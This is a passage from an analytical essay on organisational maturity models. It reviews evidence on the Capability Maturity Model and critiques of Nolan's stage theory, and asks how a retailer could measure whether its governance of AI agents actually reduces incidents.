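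The row on ambiguous requirements may be discouraging for escalation. A refund under a clear rule resembles a project with clear requirements, while a conflict that no rule covers is closer to a project with ambiguous requirements, where a disciplined process made little difference during development. However, for defects that users found after release, higher levels helped about equally whether the requirements were clear or not. The comparison with agents is only an analogy, but it suggests that the retailer should expect maturity to help more with routine cases than with new ones.

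Studies confined to successful organisations can't establish whether moving up a level helps. Agrawal and Chari examined 37 level 5 projects from four organisations and found that most factors thought to influence effort, quality and development time had less effect there. Because the sample included no projects at lower levels, the study can't separate the effect of maturity from that of the kind of organisation that reaches level 5.

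### A stage theory that failed its tests

Richard Nolan's theory of computing, first published in 1973, claimed that organisations grow through a fixed series of stages, a bolder claim than the Capability Maturity Model's. *Evolution and organizational information systems* (King and Kraemer, 1984) recounts that Nolan began with three firms whose computing budgets seemed to follow an S-shaped curve. He divided the curve into four stages. Companies introduced computers, let their use spread, imposed controls when costs rose, and finally found a balance in which spending grew slowly.

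Spending did not slow as Nolan had predicted. By 1979, he had added two more stages and attributed the continued growth to new technology and to what organisations had learned. King and Kraemer object that Nolan rewrote the theory to fit the result. They also cite other researchers' tests. In one, computing budgets in Californian local governments tended to grow in a straight line. Another, a study of 273 organisations, did not find the more formal data administration that Nolan had predicted for mature departments. In King and Kraemer's own study of 56 cities in ten countries, the cities with the most "mature" policies had the worst problems with computing.

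In *A critique of the stage hypothesis* (1984), Benbasat and colleagues reviewed seven empirical studies and concluded that the studies together cast considerable doubt on the theory. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Stages of DP Growth* (1983), Drury could not confirm the stages using Nolan's full set of benchmarks, though some individual benchmarks were related to management issues.

The theory had some support. Mahmood and Becker (1985), in *Effect of Organizational Maturity on End-Users' Satisfaction with Information Systems*, found that Nolan's measures of maturity were related to users' satisfaction as a group, although each alone predicted it poorly. King and Kraemer themselves find many of Nolan's historical descriptions convincing. They add that one can read "maturity" as a temporary balance that new technology upsets, rather than as a final state. This reading suits AI agents,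 since a new model can undo a company's progress. It is also harder to refute, because any setback can count as the start of another cycle.

To explain the results for the cities, King and Kraemer suggest that the cities had adopted mature policies without yet making them work, or that organisations learn less from experience than Nolan supposed. Problems may also have led some cities to adopt the policies. Similarly, a company that has just suffered a serious incident with its agents may hire auditors and rise two levels, and a survey would then show high maturity alongside a bad record.

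### Fixed order, and what would count as evidence

A fixed order is defensible where one practice depends on another. The retailer can't measure waiting times until its software records when each case arrives, and it should verify who holds authority before writing the names into an approval list. But these dependencies between particular practices don't mean that a whole company has to pass through an "ad hoc" stage. A new retailer with two agents could write precise scopes and test its fallback actions before the first refund.

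Neither McKinsey's surveys nor Poudyal's test measures whether organisations with more mature governance of agents have fewer incidents. None of McKinsey's ten main findings for 2026 compares incident rates at different levels of maturity. The software studies support a link between process and quality, but they concern another field and most examine a single firm.

Incident counts alone could also mislead. Suppose the retailer's agents cause 20 incidents a year and staff notice half of them. After a year of better governance, the agents cause 12 and staff notice 11. The official count has risen from 10 to 11, although the actual number of incidents has fallen by 40%.

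The retailer could get a better answer by introducing the new practices one domain at a time, in random order, and comparing the domains that have them with those still waiting. It could also plant the same number of test errors in each domain to see what share of them its staff detect, and correct its incident counts accordingly. With few domains and few serious incidents, the trial would be slow. Several companies could shorten it by using the same definitions and pooling their results.
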